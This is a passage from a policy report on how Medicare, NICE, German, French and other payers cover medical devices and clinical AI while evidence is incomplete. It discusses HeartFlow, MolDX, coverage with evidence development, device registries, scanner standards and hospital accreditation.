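HeartFlow's AI software has gone through most of these stages. A CT scan can show that a coronary artery has narrowed, but it is less good at showing whether the narrowing restricts blood flow enough to cause chest pain. The software uses AI to outline the arteries on the scan, then simulates blood flow through them. The older way to check whether a narrowing restricts flow is an invasive angiogram, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

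NICE's *HeartFlow FFRCT for estimating fractional flow reserve from coronary CT angiography* recommended the analysis in 2017, when it cost £700 per test. The guidance excluded some groups, including patients with an acute coronary problem, because nobody had evaluated the software's safety and effectiveness in them. In a later update, NICE estimated that avoiding invasive tests and treatment could save £391 per patient, and at least £9.4 million for the NHS in England by 2022. American clinics have had billing codes for the analysis since 2018.

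The recommendation alone did not lead to wide use in England. In *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*, Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues (2025) blame the price, tight hospital budgets and doctors' inability to see how the software reached its results. NHS England then paid for the analysis centrally, and 27 hospitals adopted it within a year.

Fairbairn and colleagues studied 90,553 patients who had a coronary CT scan at those hospitals, comparing those scanned before the software arrived with those scanned afterwards. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means that an event was less common after the software arrived, allowing for differences in age and illness.

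| Outcome within two years | Before | After | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.00 (0.93–1.08) |
| Heart attack | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.18 (1.05–1.34) |
| Any invasive angiogram | 16.0% | 14.9% | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |
| Invasive angiogram with no treatment afterwards | 8.7% | 7.3% | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) |
| Stent or bypass operation | 7.3% | 7.6% | 1.06 (1.01–1.11) |

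The software seems to have done what NICE expected, since fewer patients had an invasive test that led to no treatment. Other heart tests fell too, from 189 to 167 per 1,000 patients. Hospitals also appear to have improved with practice. Among patients who had the analysis, the rate of further tests was lower after a hospital's first 75 cases.

The heart attack result is harder to interpret. Fairbairn and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and made no difference to heart attacks, but their adjusted analysis found 18% more. A second analysis, matching similar patients from the two periods, found no significant difference. Only about 14% of the later patients had the AI analysis, and more of their follow-up fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the software may well not be the cause. But the study can't rule it out, so a payer would have good reason to keep checking.

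The study also shows why a payer should wait for the adjusted figures. Based on the same study, HeartFlow's *Recent Study from England's National Health Service Highlights Positive Impact* (2023) announced a "significant reduction" in deaths. The published paper found no such reduction after adjustment, because the earlier patients had slightly more heart failure, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The paper lists HeartFlow among its author affiliations, which, if anything, makes the null result on deaths more credible.

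It is still unclear whether the NHS saved money. For every 1,000 patients scanned after the software arrived, hospitals ordered about 143 AI analyses, and patients had roughly 11 fewer invasive angiograms and 22 fewer other tests. At the 2017 price, the analyses would cost about £100,000, or about £3,000 for each test avoided. This estimate is crude because the NHS may have paid less by then and because it leaves out the cost of the extra stents. Fairbairn and colleagues leave the overall cost to future research.

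Hospitals also faced obstacles other than money. When the programme ended, 54 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts were using the software, even though central funding was unlimited. Many hospitals took up to three years to set up the computer systems and data agreements. Local NHS bodies now pay for the analysis, which is available in 56 hospitals according to Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's *Futuristic 3D heart scans on NHS speed up diagnosis and save millions*.

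NICE recommended the software mainly because it was accurate and the cost model predicted savings. Evidence from routine use on this scale became available eight years later. Digital Health reports that devices no longer need to save money to win a recommendation, so a similar product would now face a less demanding financial test.

### MolDX, a payer that reviews accuracy

For years, a US Medicare contractor has reviewed whether genetic tests work, largely because FDA doesn't review most of them. Many are "laboratory-developed tests", which a single laboratory designs and performs. Federal rules require the laboratory to be certified but don't require proof that the test helps patients. FDA issued a rule to extend its oversight to these tests, but a federal court struck it down in 2025.

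The contractor, Palmetto GBA, calls its programme MolDX. Its *MolDX Manual* (2013) records that the programme had expanded to several Medicare regions by 2015. CGS Medicare's *Technical Assessment* (2021) describes the same process for laboratories that bill another contractor.

A laboratory first registers its test and receives a unique identifier. Many genetic tests share a billing code, so a claim without the identifier doesn't show which test the patient had. AI products that share a code create the same problem. A test then needs a technical assessment if it is laboratory-developed, reads many stretches of DNA at once, uses new technology or has no proven clinical benefit. According to Palmetto GBA's *Technical Assessment*, the laboratory should stop submitting claims for the test during the review and must provide evidence of three things. The last column applies them to the fracture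 software.

| Requirement | Question for a genetic test of a prostate tumour | Equivalent for fracture software |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Does the laboratory get the same correct reading from the same sample? | Does the software give consistent results on different scanners? |
| Clinical validity | Do men with high scores have more dangerous cancers? | Are the marked areas really fractures? |
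| Clinical utility | Do men get better treatment because of the score? | Do patients get better treatment because of the marks? |

A test can have analytical and clinical validity but still lack clinical utility. If doctors would recommend surgery to the same men whatever the score, even a perfectly accurate test would not change their treatment. When FDA reviews a genetic test, it assesses analytical and clinical validity but not clinical utility, so MolDX can require evidence that FDA does not.

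The programme also reviews some algorithms. Palmetto GBA's *Technical Assessment Checklist* (2025) requires evidence of clinical validity and utility for any test based on a new or proprietary algorithm. It has a separate section for laboratories that change the method of a test after it has passed. Medicare's add-on payment, by contrast, involves only one review of clinical improvement.

The results of MolDX are hard to judge because figures on how many tests it has approved, refused or delayed are scarce. One test it approved is Prolaris, which Myriad sells to help estimate how aggressive a prostate cancer is. AJMC's *After delays reimbursement approvals seen for diagnostic tests* reports that Medicare agreed to pay for it after a period of disputes between CMS and the industry. Ten days after the announcement, Myriad said that a leading set of American cancer guidelines had included the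 test. This suggests that the reviewers agreed with expert opinion, but one approval is not evidence about the tests that MolDX turned away.

Most of the disputes were about clinical utility, which, according to AJMC, the programme increasingly required companies to demonstrate. The companies have a fair point about timing, because prostate cancer can take ten years or more to cause harm, and a laboratory that can't bill Medicare during the review has to pay for its studies from other income. A large company can probably manage this, but a small one may give up on a useful test.

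Even so, the requirement seems justified for a test that could persuade a man to have surgery or forgo it. If Medicare paid based on accuracy alone, the company would have little reason to find out whether its test improved anyone's treatment. Delay is the more serious complaint, but a payer could reduce it by publishing deadlines and stating early which studies it would accept.

Frequent updates would be a bigger problem if a payer used this process for AI. A laboratory may change its method once in several years, while a software company may release several versions in a single year. Fully reviewing each version would overwhelm the reviewers, but if they let the company decide which changes were important, they might never hear about an update that made the software worse.

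## Can a payer pay now and require the evidence later?

Waiting for full evidence delays patients' access to a product and leaves the company to fund its studies without any income from it, but covering the product at once gives the company much less reason to finish the studies. Coverage with evidence development is a compromise in which the payer pays only while patients are enrolled in a study or registry that gathers the missing evidence. Medicare has used it since 2005, and Germany, France and England have created their own early-access schemes for software.

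### How Medicare's scheme works

CMS can require later evidence only as a condition of a national coverage decision. It includes any study requirements in the proposal it publishes for comment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025) that a final decision should take nine months, or twelve if CMS commissions an outside review. After the decision, a manufacturer, medical society or research group proposes a study, and once CMS approves it, Medicare pays for the patients enrolled. CMS has no deadline for approving the study or reviewing its findings.

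The missing evidence usually concerns Medicare patients. A trial that satisfies FDA may have enrolled few people who are over 75 or have several illnesses, as Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022) explain in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, a review of the whole programme.

The rule for transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) shows what hospitals have to report. In this procedure, a doctor threads a new heart valve through a blood vessel, which spares the patient open-heart surgery. Under CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD) Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)* (2019), the hospital had to take part in a national, audited registry that accepted every manufacturer's valve and followed patients for at least a year. The registry had to enrol patients consecutively, so a hospital could not leave out those who did badly. It tracked eight outcomes:

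- death
- stroke
- transient ischaemic attacks, or "mini-strokes"
- major damage to blood vessels
- acute kidney injury
- repeat valve procedures
- new permanent pacemakers
- quality of life

The registry also had to let researchers examine whether features of the patient, doctor or hospital predicted each outcome. The rule's standards required studies to publish their results, even negative ones, within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

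The cycle ends when CMS reconsiders the decision and removes the study requirement, according to CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development*. Anyone may request a reconsideration. CMS can also withdraw the national decision, which leaves coverage decisions to its regional contractors.

### The record since 2005

Zeitler and colleagues counted 27 coverage decisions with study requirements between 2005 and 2022. CMS had lifted the requirement for four, after 4 to 12 years: carotid artery stents, implantable defibrillators, MRI scans for people with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for chronic wounds. It had withdrawn two decisions, on artificial hearts after 13 years and on home oxygen for cluster headaches after 10. The other 21 were still open, although some were only about a year old.

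Four of the 27, including home oxygen, never had an approved study or registry. Medicare would pay for home oxygen only within a study, but nobody set one up, so the treatment was essentially unavailable to patients under that policy for ten years. Companies had little commercial interest in funding research on oxygen, whereas a few large manufacturers of defibrillators stood to gain a big market.

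*Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to the program's studies. CMS had approved 116 studies of 26 items and services by July 2023.

| Status in July 2023 | Studies | With at least one publication |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32 | 21 |
| Active, no longer recruiting | 26 | 17 |
| Recruiting | 26 | 9 |
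| Terminated | 14 | 4 |
| Status unknown | 16 | 2 |
| Suspended or not yet recruiting | 2 | 0 |

Just over a quarter of the studies were complete, and about a third of those had no publication. The programme's studies still led to 556 publications, more than 80% of them in cardiology, and treatment guidelines cited many of them. Janda and colleagues cannot tell whether researchers would have done the same studies without Medicare's requirement. The concentration in cardiology suggests that the requirement works best where a professional society already runs a registry and manufacturers have money to spend. Clinical AI has many manufacturers but no comparable national registry.

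### What the defibrillator registry found

An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart when it enters a dangerous rhythm. In 2005 CMS extended coverage to people with weak hearts who had never had such a rhythm but were at risk of one. Trials had supported this use in certain patients, but CMS wanted to know what happened in ordinary practice, so it required hospitals to enter these implants in a registry, which the American College of Cardiology ran from 2006. Hospitals recorded the patient's heart function and medical history, the doctor's specialty and any complications before discharge.

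In a 2011 JAMA study, Sana Al-Khatib of Duke University and her colleagues used the registry to examine 111,707 implants from January 2006 to June 2009. They found that the evidence did not support 25,145 of them, or 22.5%. Most of those patients had newly diagnosed heart failure or had had a heart attack in the previous 40 days. Others had recently had bypass surgery or had the most severe heart failure symptoms. Guidelines did not recommend a preventive defibrillator for any of these groups.

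| | Implants within the evidence | Implants outside the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 0.18% | 0.57% |
| Had any complication | 2.41% | 3.23% |

Patients whose implants the evidence did not support were sicker to begin with, so these differences do not measure harm from the implants alone. The share of implants without that support ranged from 20.8% for electrophysiologists, who specialise in heart rhythm, to 36.1% for chest surgeons. It fell only slightly, from 24.5% in 2006 to 21.7% in 2009, while hospitals were reporting the implants to a registry that Medicare required.

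In October 2015 the Justice Department announced that 457 hospitals would pay more than $250 million to settle allegations that they had billed Medicare for defibrillators implanted too soon after a heart attack, bypass surgery or angioplasty. The settlements did not establish liability. A cardiac nurse and a billing consultant had brought the main whistleblower suit in 2008, three years before the JAMA paper, so that paper's analysis of the registry did not prompt it. The registry showed how common the problem was, but the case rested on the waiting periods in Medicare's coverage rule, which gave the government grounds to punish it. A 2018 JAMA study of registry data found that implants outside Medicare's criteria fell substantially after the investigation became known, including at hospitals that never settled.

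The registry was much less useful for finding out whether the device helped. It followed patients only until they left hospital, so by itself it could not show how long they lived or whether the defibrillator ever fired. It also burdened hospitals. Zeitler and colleagues, including Al-Khatib, write that hospitals never built the data entry into their normal work, which gave them a strong motive to leave the registry when CMS dropped the requirement in 2018.

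A similar registry for AI could probably detect inappropriate use long before it could establish a benefit. A hospital could show how often doctors used stroke software outside its tested purpose by recording only the type of scan, the reason for it and the patient's main characteristics. It would have to follow patients for months to find out whether they were less disabled.

### The heart-valve registry after 14 years

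Medicare first covered TAVR in 2012, on condition that hospitals took part in a registry. On 15 June 2026 CMS proposed dropping the evidence requirement for patients with symptoms and covering patients with severe disease but no symptoms if they enrolled in an approved study (Kelly, 2026, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*). The final decision in September made both changes (Zenopa, 2026, *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards*). Edwards Lifesciences, the largest maker of the valves, had asked CMS to reopen the rule after a trial favoured early treatment and FDA approved its valve for people without symptoms.

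A payer that demands too much evidence can also harm patients, because the delay can leave dangerous disease untreated. Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026), citing CMS's decision memo, reports an American study in which about 45% of patients with untreated severe disease died within four years.

Doctors who perform the procedure disagreed with CMS about how much reporting should continue. In January, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons wanted the requirement to stay until there was enough evidence on how long the valves last and how often patients need another one (STS, 2026). The June proposal did not explicitly require hospitals to join a registry (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026). The interventional cardiologists' society accepted ending the evidence requirement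 for symptomatic patients but asked CMS to keep a national audited registry mandatory (SCAI, 2026).

Two of the societies run the registry, so they have an interest here, but their concern still seems sound. In October 2026, Walter's *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem* reported an analysis of registry data in which the stroke rate had stopped falling. The analysis also linked self-expanding valves to more strokes in hospital. That association does not prove the valves are at fault, but a single manufacturer's study would probably not have found it. If participation becomes voluntary, the hospitals that leave may be the ones with the worst results.

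### Faster routes for breakthrough devices

In January 2021, CMS issued a rule under which Medicare would have covered any device with FDA's breakthrough designation for four years from its authorisation, without requiring the manufacturer to collect further evidence. CMS delayed the rule and repealed it in November 2021, before it took effect, partly because the trials behind such devices may include few Medicare patients. Some members of Congress want to revive the idea. In testimony to a House committee, Lipschutz (2025) objected that their bill would deem breakthrough devices "reasonable and necessary" without Medicare's usual review of whether they benefit its own patients.

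CMS replaced the rule in 2024 with the pathway set out in *Medicare Program; Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies*. The pathway offers certain breakthrough devices a faster national coverage decision and builds on coverage with evidence development. According to a CMS fact sheet (2024), CMS would discuss the evidence gaps with the manufacturer early, and studies could use any design suited to the question. But GAO reports that CMS expected to take at most five candidates a year. FDA had granted 1,246 breakthrough designations by the end of 2025, though many of those devices have not reached the market.

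In April 2026, CMS stopped taking new candidates for the pathway and announced another, Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device coverage (RAPID). Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage* reports that the two agencies will work with manufacturers earlier in development, so that the evidence for FDA can also support a coverage decision. In *CMS and FDA Announce New RAPID Program for Medicare Coverage* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the wait between authorisation and national coverage to shrink to as little as two months. CMS issued the proposed procedure in August, and Orrick's *RAPID Response* (2026) explains that RAPID takes effect only when CMS publishes a final notice.

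RAPID moves evidence collection to before the sale. This is better for patients if the trials include people like them, but the trials can't show how software performs after two years of updates in ordinary hospitals. RAPID would also leave out most clinical AI, which reaches the market through the 510(k) route without a breakthrough designation.

CMS makes few national coverage decisions of any kind. It completed 53 coverage analyses from October 2012 to February 2025, about four a year for all of medicine. With 1,430 AI devices authorised, CMS could use this route for only a few of them unless it covered whole classes of software at once.

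### Germany's prescribable apps

Germany sets a time limit on provisional payment for software. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe certain health apps, known as DiGA, that help patients manage conditions such as depression, back pain and tinnitus. The statutory insurers, which cover about 90% of the population, must pay for them. Most of the apps resemble structured courses of therapy more than the scan-reading AI in American hospitals, but they raise the same problem of paying for software whose benefit is uncertain.

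The company applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, which has three months to decide. The institute checks safety, data protection and whether the app has a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how care works for the patient, such as better adherence to treatment. If the company already has a comparative study showing this effect, the app can go straight onto the permanent list. If not, the company can ask for a provisional listing. It must then analyse existing data to show that a benefit is plausible, and submit a plan for a proper study by an independent institution.

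A provisional listing lasts 12 months, and the institute can extend it by up to 12 more. The company then has to submit a study that compares patients who use the app with patients who do not. If the study fails, the institute removes the app, and the company must wait at least a year and bring new evidence before reapplying. A 2024 law opened the scheme to software in a higher risk class but excluded those products from provisional listing. German lawmakers evidently thought it acceptable to pay before seeing the study only when a mistake was unlikely to cause serious harm.

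By the end of 2024, the directory had listed nearly 70 apps, according to the insurers' national association. Fewer than one in five had proved their benefit when they entered. More than 30 had permanent status, and roughly ten had left. One of those, the migraine app M-sense, left after its trial did not show the expected benefit.

This turnover is much faster than Medicare's, but the studies have weaknesses. Patients know whether they have the app, and many of the main outcomes are their own reports of how they feel, so part of the measured benefit may come from expectation. Dropout also tends to be high in trials of health apps. A permanent listing means that an app passed an easier test than one based on hospital admissions or deaths.

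Price has caused most of the conflict. The company sets its own price for the first year, within limits, and a price negotiated with the insurers applies from the thirteenth month. First-year prices averaged more than €500 per prescription, usually for 90 days, while negotiated prices averaged a little over €200. If 1,000 patients received an app at €500 and the negotiated price turned out to be €220, the insurers would have paid €280,000 more in the first year than at the negotiated price, and they would not get that money back.

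The lower price can also hurt the company. An arbitration board cut the price of zanadio, an app for obesity, from about €500 to €218. The new price applied retroactively to every prescription after the first year. The app's maker filed for insolvency in 2023, and another firm took over the app. A payer that wants small companies to run good studies has to consider whether they can survive a lower price.

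The 2024 law also requires that, from 2026, at least 20% of an app's negotiated price depend on performance, which would put at least €44 of a €220 price at risk. Companies must also report how often and how long patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health, and the institute is to publish the figures. Few payers have tried linking payment to monitoring after deployment. But heavy use does not prove that an app works, and patients who gave up on it are the least likely to answer a questionnaire. It is too soon to know whether the new prices will change how companies design or maintain their apps.

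### France and England

France introduced a similar scheme in 2023, called PECAN, for digital treatments and for software that monitors patients at home. The product must have a CE mark, appear innovative and have studies under way that could support a permanent listing. The national health authority advises on the application, and ministers decide. Payment lasts one year and cannot be renewed. The state sets a flat price, which for digital treatments cannot exceed €780 per patient per year. This avoids Germany's high first-year prices, but one year is a short time to finish a trial and pass a full assessment. Only a handful of products had entered by 2025, so there is little evidence yet on whether companies complete the studies.

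In England, NICE makes early value assessments of promising technologies that do not yet have enough evidence for full guidance. It reviews the existing evidence, lists the gaps and decides whether the NHS can use the product while the gaps are filled. NICE reached opposite decisions in two assessments of AI for X-rays.

In January 2025, NICE recommended four programs that mark possible fractures on X-rays, for use in urgent care while more evidence is collected. A clinician still reads each X-ray, and a radiologist usually reviews it later, so NICE considered the risk low. In September 2023, it had declined to recommend AI for chest X-rays of patients referred by their family doctors with possible lung cancer. The reviewers had found no suitable studies comparing a radiologist using the software with one working alone on such patients. NICE advised hospitals to use it only in research, with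 funding from outside the core NHS budget.

The difference seems reasonable. A missed wrist fracture usually comes to light within days, whereas a wrongly reassuring chest X-ray can delay a cancer diagnosis for months. But the assessments come with no funding, and some funding does not depend on them. In autumn 2023, shortly after NICE called for more research on AI for chest X-rays, the government shared £21 million among 64 NHS trusts to introduce AI for chest scans.

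| Scheme | Time limit | If the evidence does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's coverage with evidence development | None | The condition continues until CMS reopens the decision |
| Germany's app directory | 12 months, plus up to 12 more | The app loses its listing |
| France's PECAN | 12 months | Early payment stops |
| NICE's early value assessment | Set in each evidence plan | NICE can change its advice, but hospitals decide what to buy |

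### Does provisional payment become permanent?

Critics of these schemes worry that a payer will find it hard to stop paying for a product that doctors and patients have come to rely on, whatever the studies show. Medicare's record gives them some support. CMS had not ended a study requirement by refusing coverage nationwide in any of the 27 cases that Zeitler and colleagues reviewed. Even when CMS withdrew two of its decisions, regional contractors were still free to pay, and the manufacturer had asked for the change in the case of artificial hearts.

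*Medicare's 'Coverage With Evidence Development'* (2023), from the USC Schaeffer Center, makes the opposite complaint, that the requirement keeps patients from useful treatments. It argues that CMS should abandon the requirement or limit it to uses FDA has not approved. The home oxygen case supports this view. Zeitler and colleagues found a counterexample in Watchman, a heart implant that lowers the risk of stroke. It missed the main goal of an early trial, and they think it might not have survived without this kind of coverage.

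Both complaints can be right because they concern different designs. If Medicare pays only within a trial and nobody runs one, patients go without the treatment. If it pays for anyone in an open registry, as it did with defibrillators, it keeps paying as long as hospitals fill in the forms. The manufacturer then gains little by producing conclusive evidence, and a bad result could even lead Medicare to end coverage.

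Germany's experience suggests that a deadline solves much of this problem. Companies there know the date by which they must submit a study, and some have lost their listing. Zeitler and colleagues recommended that Medicare also set milestones and a reassessment date at the start. CMS's revised guidance, *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), includes a section on ending the evidence requirement. Deadlines suit software better than heart valves, because a valve's durability takes a decade to measure.

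None of this works without a separate payment to withhold, which Medicare has for coronary plaque analysis but not for stroke software.

### Software that changes during the study

A study of software can be out of date before it ends, because the software may change during the study. Suppose a payer covers fracture software for two years while hospitals record whether it marked each of 1,000 confirmed fractures. If it marks 92% of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. If the company releases four versions in that time, and each is used on 250 of the fractures, the margin for each version is about 3.4 points. A version that was three points worse than the others could easily go unnoticed.

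The payer could require the company to freeze the software until the study ends. The result would then be clear, but patients would go without corrections for two years, and the finding would describe a version that the company was about to replace. Pooling data from all the versions avoids these problems, but the combined result could hide a bad update among good ones.

It would be better to record the version used for each patient and to run every new version on the same fixed set of test images before release. These tests would quickly reveal a large drop in accuracy, and the registry would show whether results in real patients changed in the same direction. The valve registry's finding on self-expanding valves was possible only because hospitals recorded which type each patient received.

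Someone must also decide when a change is large enough to require new evidence. For valves, the interventional cardiologists asked CMS to keep the evidence requirement for newly approved models even after lifting it for symptomatic patients in general. In Germany, a company first judges which changes to its listed app are significant and must notify the federal institute of those, and the institute then decides whether the app can stay listed.

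## Have payers made safety standards a condition of payment?

Medicare used the defibrillator registry to make hospitals report what they were doing. Congress and CMS have also tied payment directly to standards for scanners, imaging clinics, record software and hospital stays. Five of these American rules have been in force long enough to evaluate. Japan has a payment rule of this kind that covers AI.

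### A pay cut for older CT scanners

A poorly adjusted CT scanner can give a patient much more radiation than a clear image requires. In 2014 Congress told Medicare to pay less for scans on machines that lack the features in XR-29, a standard from the manufacturers' association. ACR's *XR29 Standard and How It Will Affect CT Billing and Reimbursement* (2015) lists four required features. The scanner must record the dose in a standard format and alert staff before a scan that would exceed a set dose. It must also have automatic exposure control, which adjusts the radiation to the level a good image requires, and preset protocols for adults and children.

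The cut was 5% in 2016 and has been 15% since 2017, according to CMS's *Computed Tomography Modifier Reduction List*. It applies only to the technical part of the fee, which pays for the machine and its operators.

CMS relies on providers to report themselves. Its billing instructions require a provider to add a two-letter code to any claim for a scan on a substandard machine, and the code reduces the provider's payment. Accreditors verify providers' statements during periodic reviews, according to Canon Medical's *NEMA Standard XR-29-2013*. A provider that knowingly leaves the code off risks a lawsuit for false claims.

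A clinic that does 5,000 Medicare scans a year on an old machine, with a technical fee of $100 each, would lose $75,000 a year to the cut. A $50,000 software upgrade would pay for itself in eight months, but a $400,000 new scanner would take more than five years. According to Skoufalos, when the cut began, about a third of American scanners already met the standard, a third could meet it with an upgrade, and a third could not. The rule probably had the most influence on owners in the second group.

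Even this simple standard caused trouble in billing. Before the rule took effect, Imaging Technology News reported that common billing software could not show which scanner a clinic had used. Only 29% of imaging managers in a survey had just one scanner. A payer that wanted to pay less for an outdated version of an AI program would have the same problem, because claims do not normally record the version.

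It is unclear how many owners upgraded because of the cut, since clinics replace old scanners anyway. The standard covers the machine's features but not the doses patients receive. Staff can override a dose alert, and hospitals still don't have to report excessive doses to Medicare's outpatient quality programme.

### Accreditation for imaging outside hospitals

Under a 2008 law, doctors' offices and independent imaging centres have needed accreditation since January 2012 before Medicare will pay them for producing CT, MRI or nuclear medicine images. CMS approves the private organisations that accredit them. An office without accreditation loses the whole technical payment, compared with the 15% cut for an old scanner.

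CMS could easily enforce this by comparing claims with a list of accredited offices. Mondaq's *GAO Highlights Gaps in Medicare Imaging Accreditation Framework* reports that CMS initially focused on this check. CMS focused less on what accreditation required. GAO's *Medicare Imaging Accreditation* (2013) recommended minimum national standards because CMS had not set any, and accreditors' standards differed significantly as a result. Diagnostic Imaging quotes GAO's finding that CMS had difficulty monitoring staff qualifications and image quality.

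CMS had also not specified how many audits the accreditors should carry out. Two of the three accreditors told GAO that CMS's guidance on reporting immediate dangers to patients or staff was unclear. The requirement was less than a year old when GAO reviewed it, so some of these problems probably arose because it was new.

GAO's *Medicare Imaging Accreditation* (2014) examined whether the accreditation requirement affected patients' access to scans. The number of scans in offices fell from 2009 to 2010, before the requirement, and fell at a similar rate from 2011 to 2012. Accreditation therefore did not obviously drive many clinics out of business, although other payment changes in those years make its effect hard to isolate. GAO did not measure whether the scans became safer or more accurate.

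### Certified record software

The largest of the five programmes paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, a doctor could earn up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years, and a hospital could earn millions. To qualify, they had to use certified software in specified ways, such as prescribing electronically. From 2015, Medicare cut the fees of doctors who did not take part, by 1% at first and by 3% in 2017.

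Approved laboratories tested each software product against federal criteria, so each customer didn't need a separate test. Doctors and hospitals then reported that they had used the software as required, and auditors checked a sample of these reports.

Hospitals adopted electronic records faster once the programme began. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that could earn the bonus with specialised hospitals that could not. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year after it began. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The two groups differ in many ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the bonus.

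The effect on safety was smaller. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) used a test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients and see whether the software warns them. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%. After nearly a decade of certification, hospitals' systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. This was partly because each hospital configures its own warnings, so certifying a product could not establish how well it worked at a particular hospital.

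In 2017 the software vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had obtained its certification falsely. According to the Justice Department, its software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company had typed in only the codes the certification test required. An AI vendor could do something similar if it knew which images a payer would test its product on.

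### No extra payment for harm in hospital

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for certain complications that they could reasonably have prevented. These included falls, severe pressure sores, objects left inside surgical patients and infections from catheters. Medicare pays a fixed price for a stay based on the patient's diagnosis group, and a complication can move the patient into a more expensive group. After the change, Medicare ignored the listed complications when it set the price, unless the patient already had them on arrival. It relied on the hospital's own billing codes to determine whether the patient did.

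Suppose a payer gives a hospital $12,000 for a stay without a complication and $17,000 for a stay with one. If a patient catches an infection from a catheter, the hospital now receives only $12,000, a loss of $5,000. But if the patient also has kidney failure, that condition alone qualifies the hospital for the full $17,000. Patients who catch infections in hospital are often very ill, so the penalty frequently did not reduce the payment.

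*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) also found no effect. The study followed 398 hospitals and health systems from January 2006 to March 2011 and compared two infections on Medicare's nonpayment list with ventilator-associated pneumonia, which was not on it. In the table, a ratio of 1.00 means that the policy did not change the existing trend.

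| Infection | On Medicare's list? | Rate after the policy relative to before | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infection from a central catheter | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Urinary infection from a catheter | Yes | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Ventilator-associated pneumonia | No | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Lee and colleagues found that hospitals with many Medicare patients improved no more than the others, although they should have if the money had mattered. The data came from a national infection-tracking system, so hospitals could not have affected the result by changing how they coded their bills. All three infections had been declining long before 2008, and hospitals may already have been doing most of what they knew how to do. The study covers only two of the listed complications, and the policy may have worked better for others.

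### Decision-support software before a scan

The rule closest to clinical AI never took full effect. The law that cut payment for old CT scanners also required doctors to consult approved software before ordering a CT, MRI, PET or other nuclear medicine scan for a Medicare patient outside an inpatient stay. The doctor would enter the patient's condition, and the software would report whether the scan met published criteria for appropriate use. Doctors could still order a scan that didn't meet the criteria, but those whose orders departed most from them would eventually have needed Medicare's permission in advance.

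CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* records the delays. Reporting was voluntary from July 2018 to the end of 2019. In January 2020 CMS began a testing period in which it denied no claims, and which it extended during the COVID-19 pandemic. It postponed the penalties until at least 2023, and later until further notice. Effective January 2024, it withdrew the regulations and told providers to stop reporting. The law still stands, but CMS has set no date for trying again to implement it.

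The doctor who ordered the scan had to consult the software, but the radiologist and the imaging facility had to include proof of the consultation on their claims. If a family doctor forgot the consultation, the radiologist would go unpaid for a scan already done. Every scan also required the offices involved to pass a code between their computers. CMS eventually concluded that it could not make this kind of reporting work.

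The Texas Medical Association also complained that the programme was costly and administratively burdensome, Freer reports in *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. The association represents doctors, who would have had to do the work, but the complaint is plausible because most orders are appropriate and doctors would have gained nothing from checking them. Since CMS never imposed a penalty, nobody knows whether the full programme would have reduced unnecessary scans.

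### Conditions of participation and private accreditors

These five rules mostly concern a particular payment, whereas conditions of participation apply to the whole hospital. State agencies inspect hospitals for CMS, but most hospitals choose a private accreditor that CMS has approved. CMS then "deems" an accredited hospital to meet the conditions.

The accreditor's surveyors arrive unannounced at least once every three years. They inspect the building, read records, interview staff and follow the care of individual patients. If they find a serious fault, the hospital has to submit a plan to correct it, and surveyors may return to check. If the fault remains, CMS can end the hospital's Medicare agreement, though almost every hospital corrects the fault before that happens. Termination normally comes within 90 days, or within 23 days when patients are in immediate danger.

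Private and state inspection seem to produce similar results. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies inspected. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the state-inspected ones, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Readmissions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals. All the hospitals faced some inspection, so the study does not show what would happen without any.

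None of Medicare's conditions of participation deals specifically with clinical AI. They require each hospital to run a programme for measuring and improving quality, and a surveyor could ask about AI when reviewing that programme. American hospitals have only voluntary guidance specific to clinical AI, most prominently from the largest accreditor.

### The Joint Commission's AI certification

In June 2025 the accreditor, the Joint Commission, began working with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that develops good practice for AI in health care. Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring guidance to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations and programmes. The first product was Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which has seven parts:

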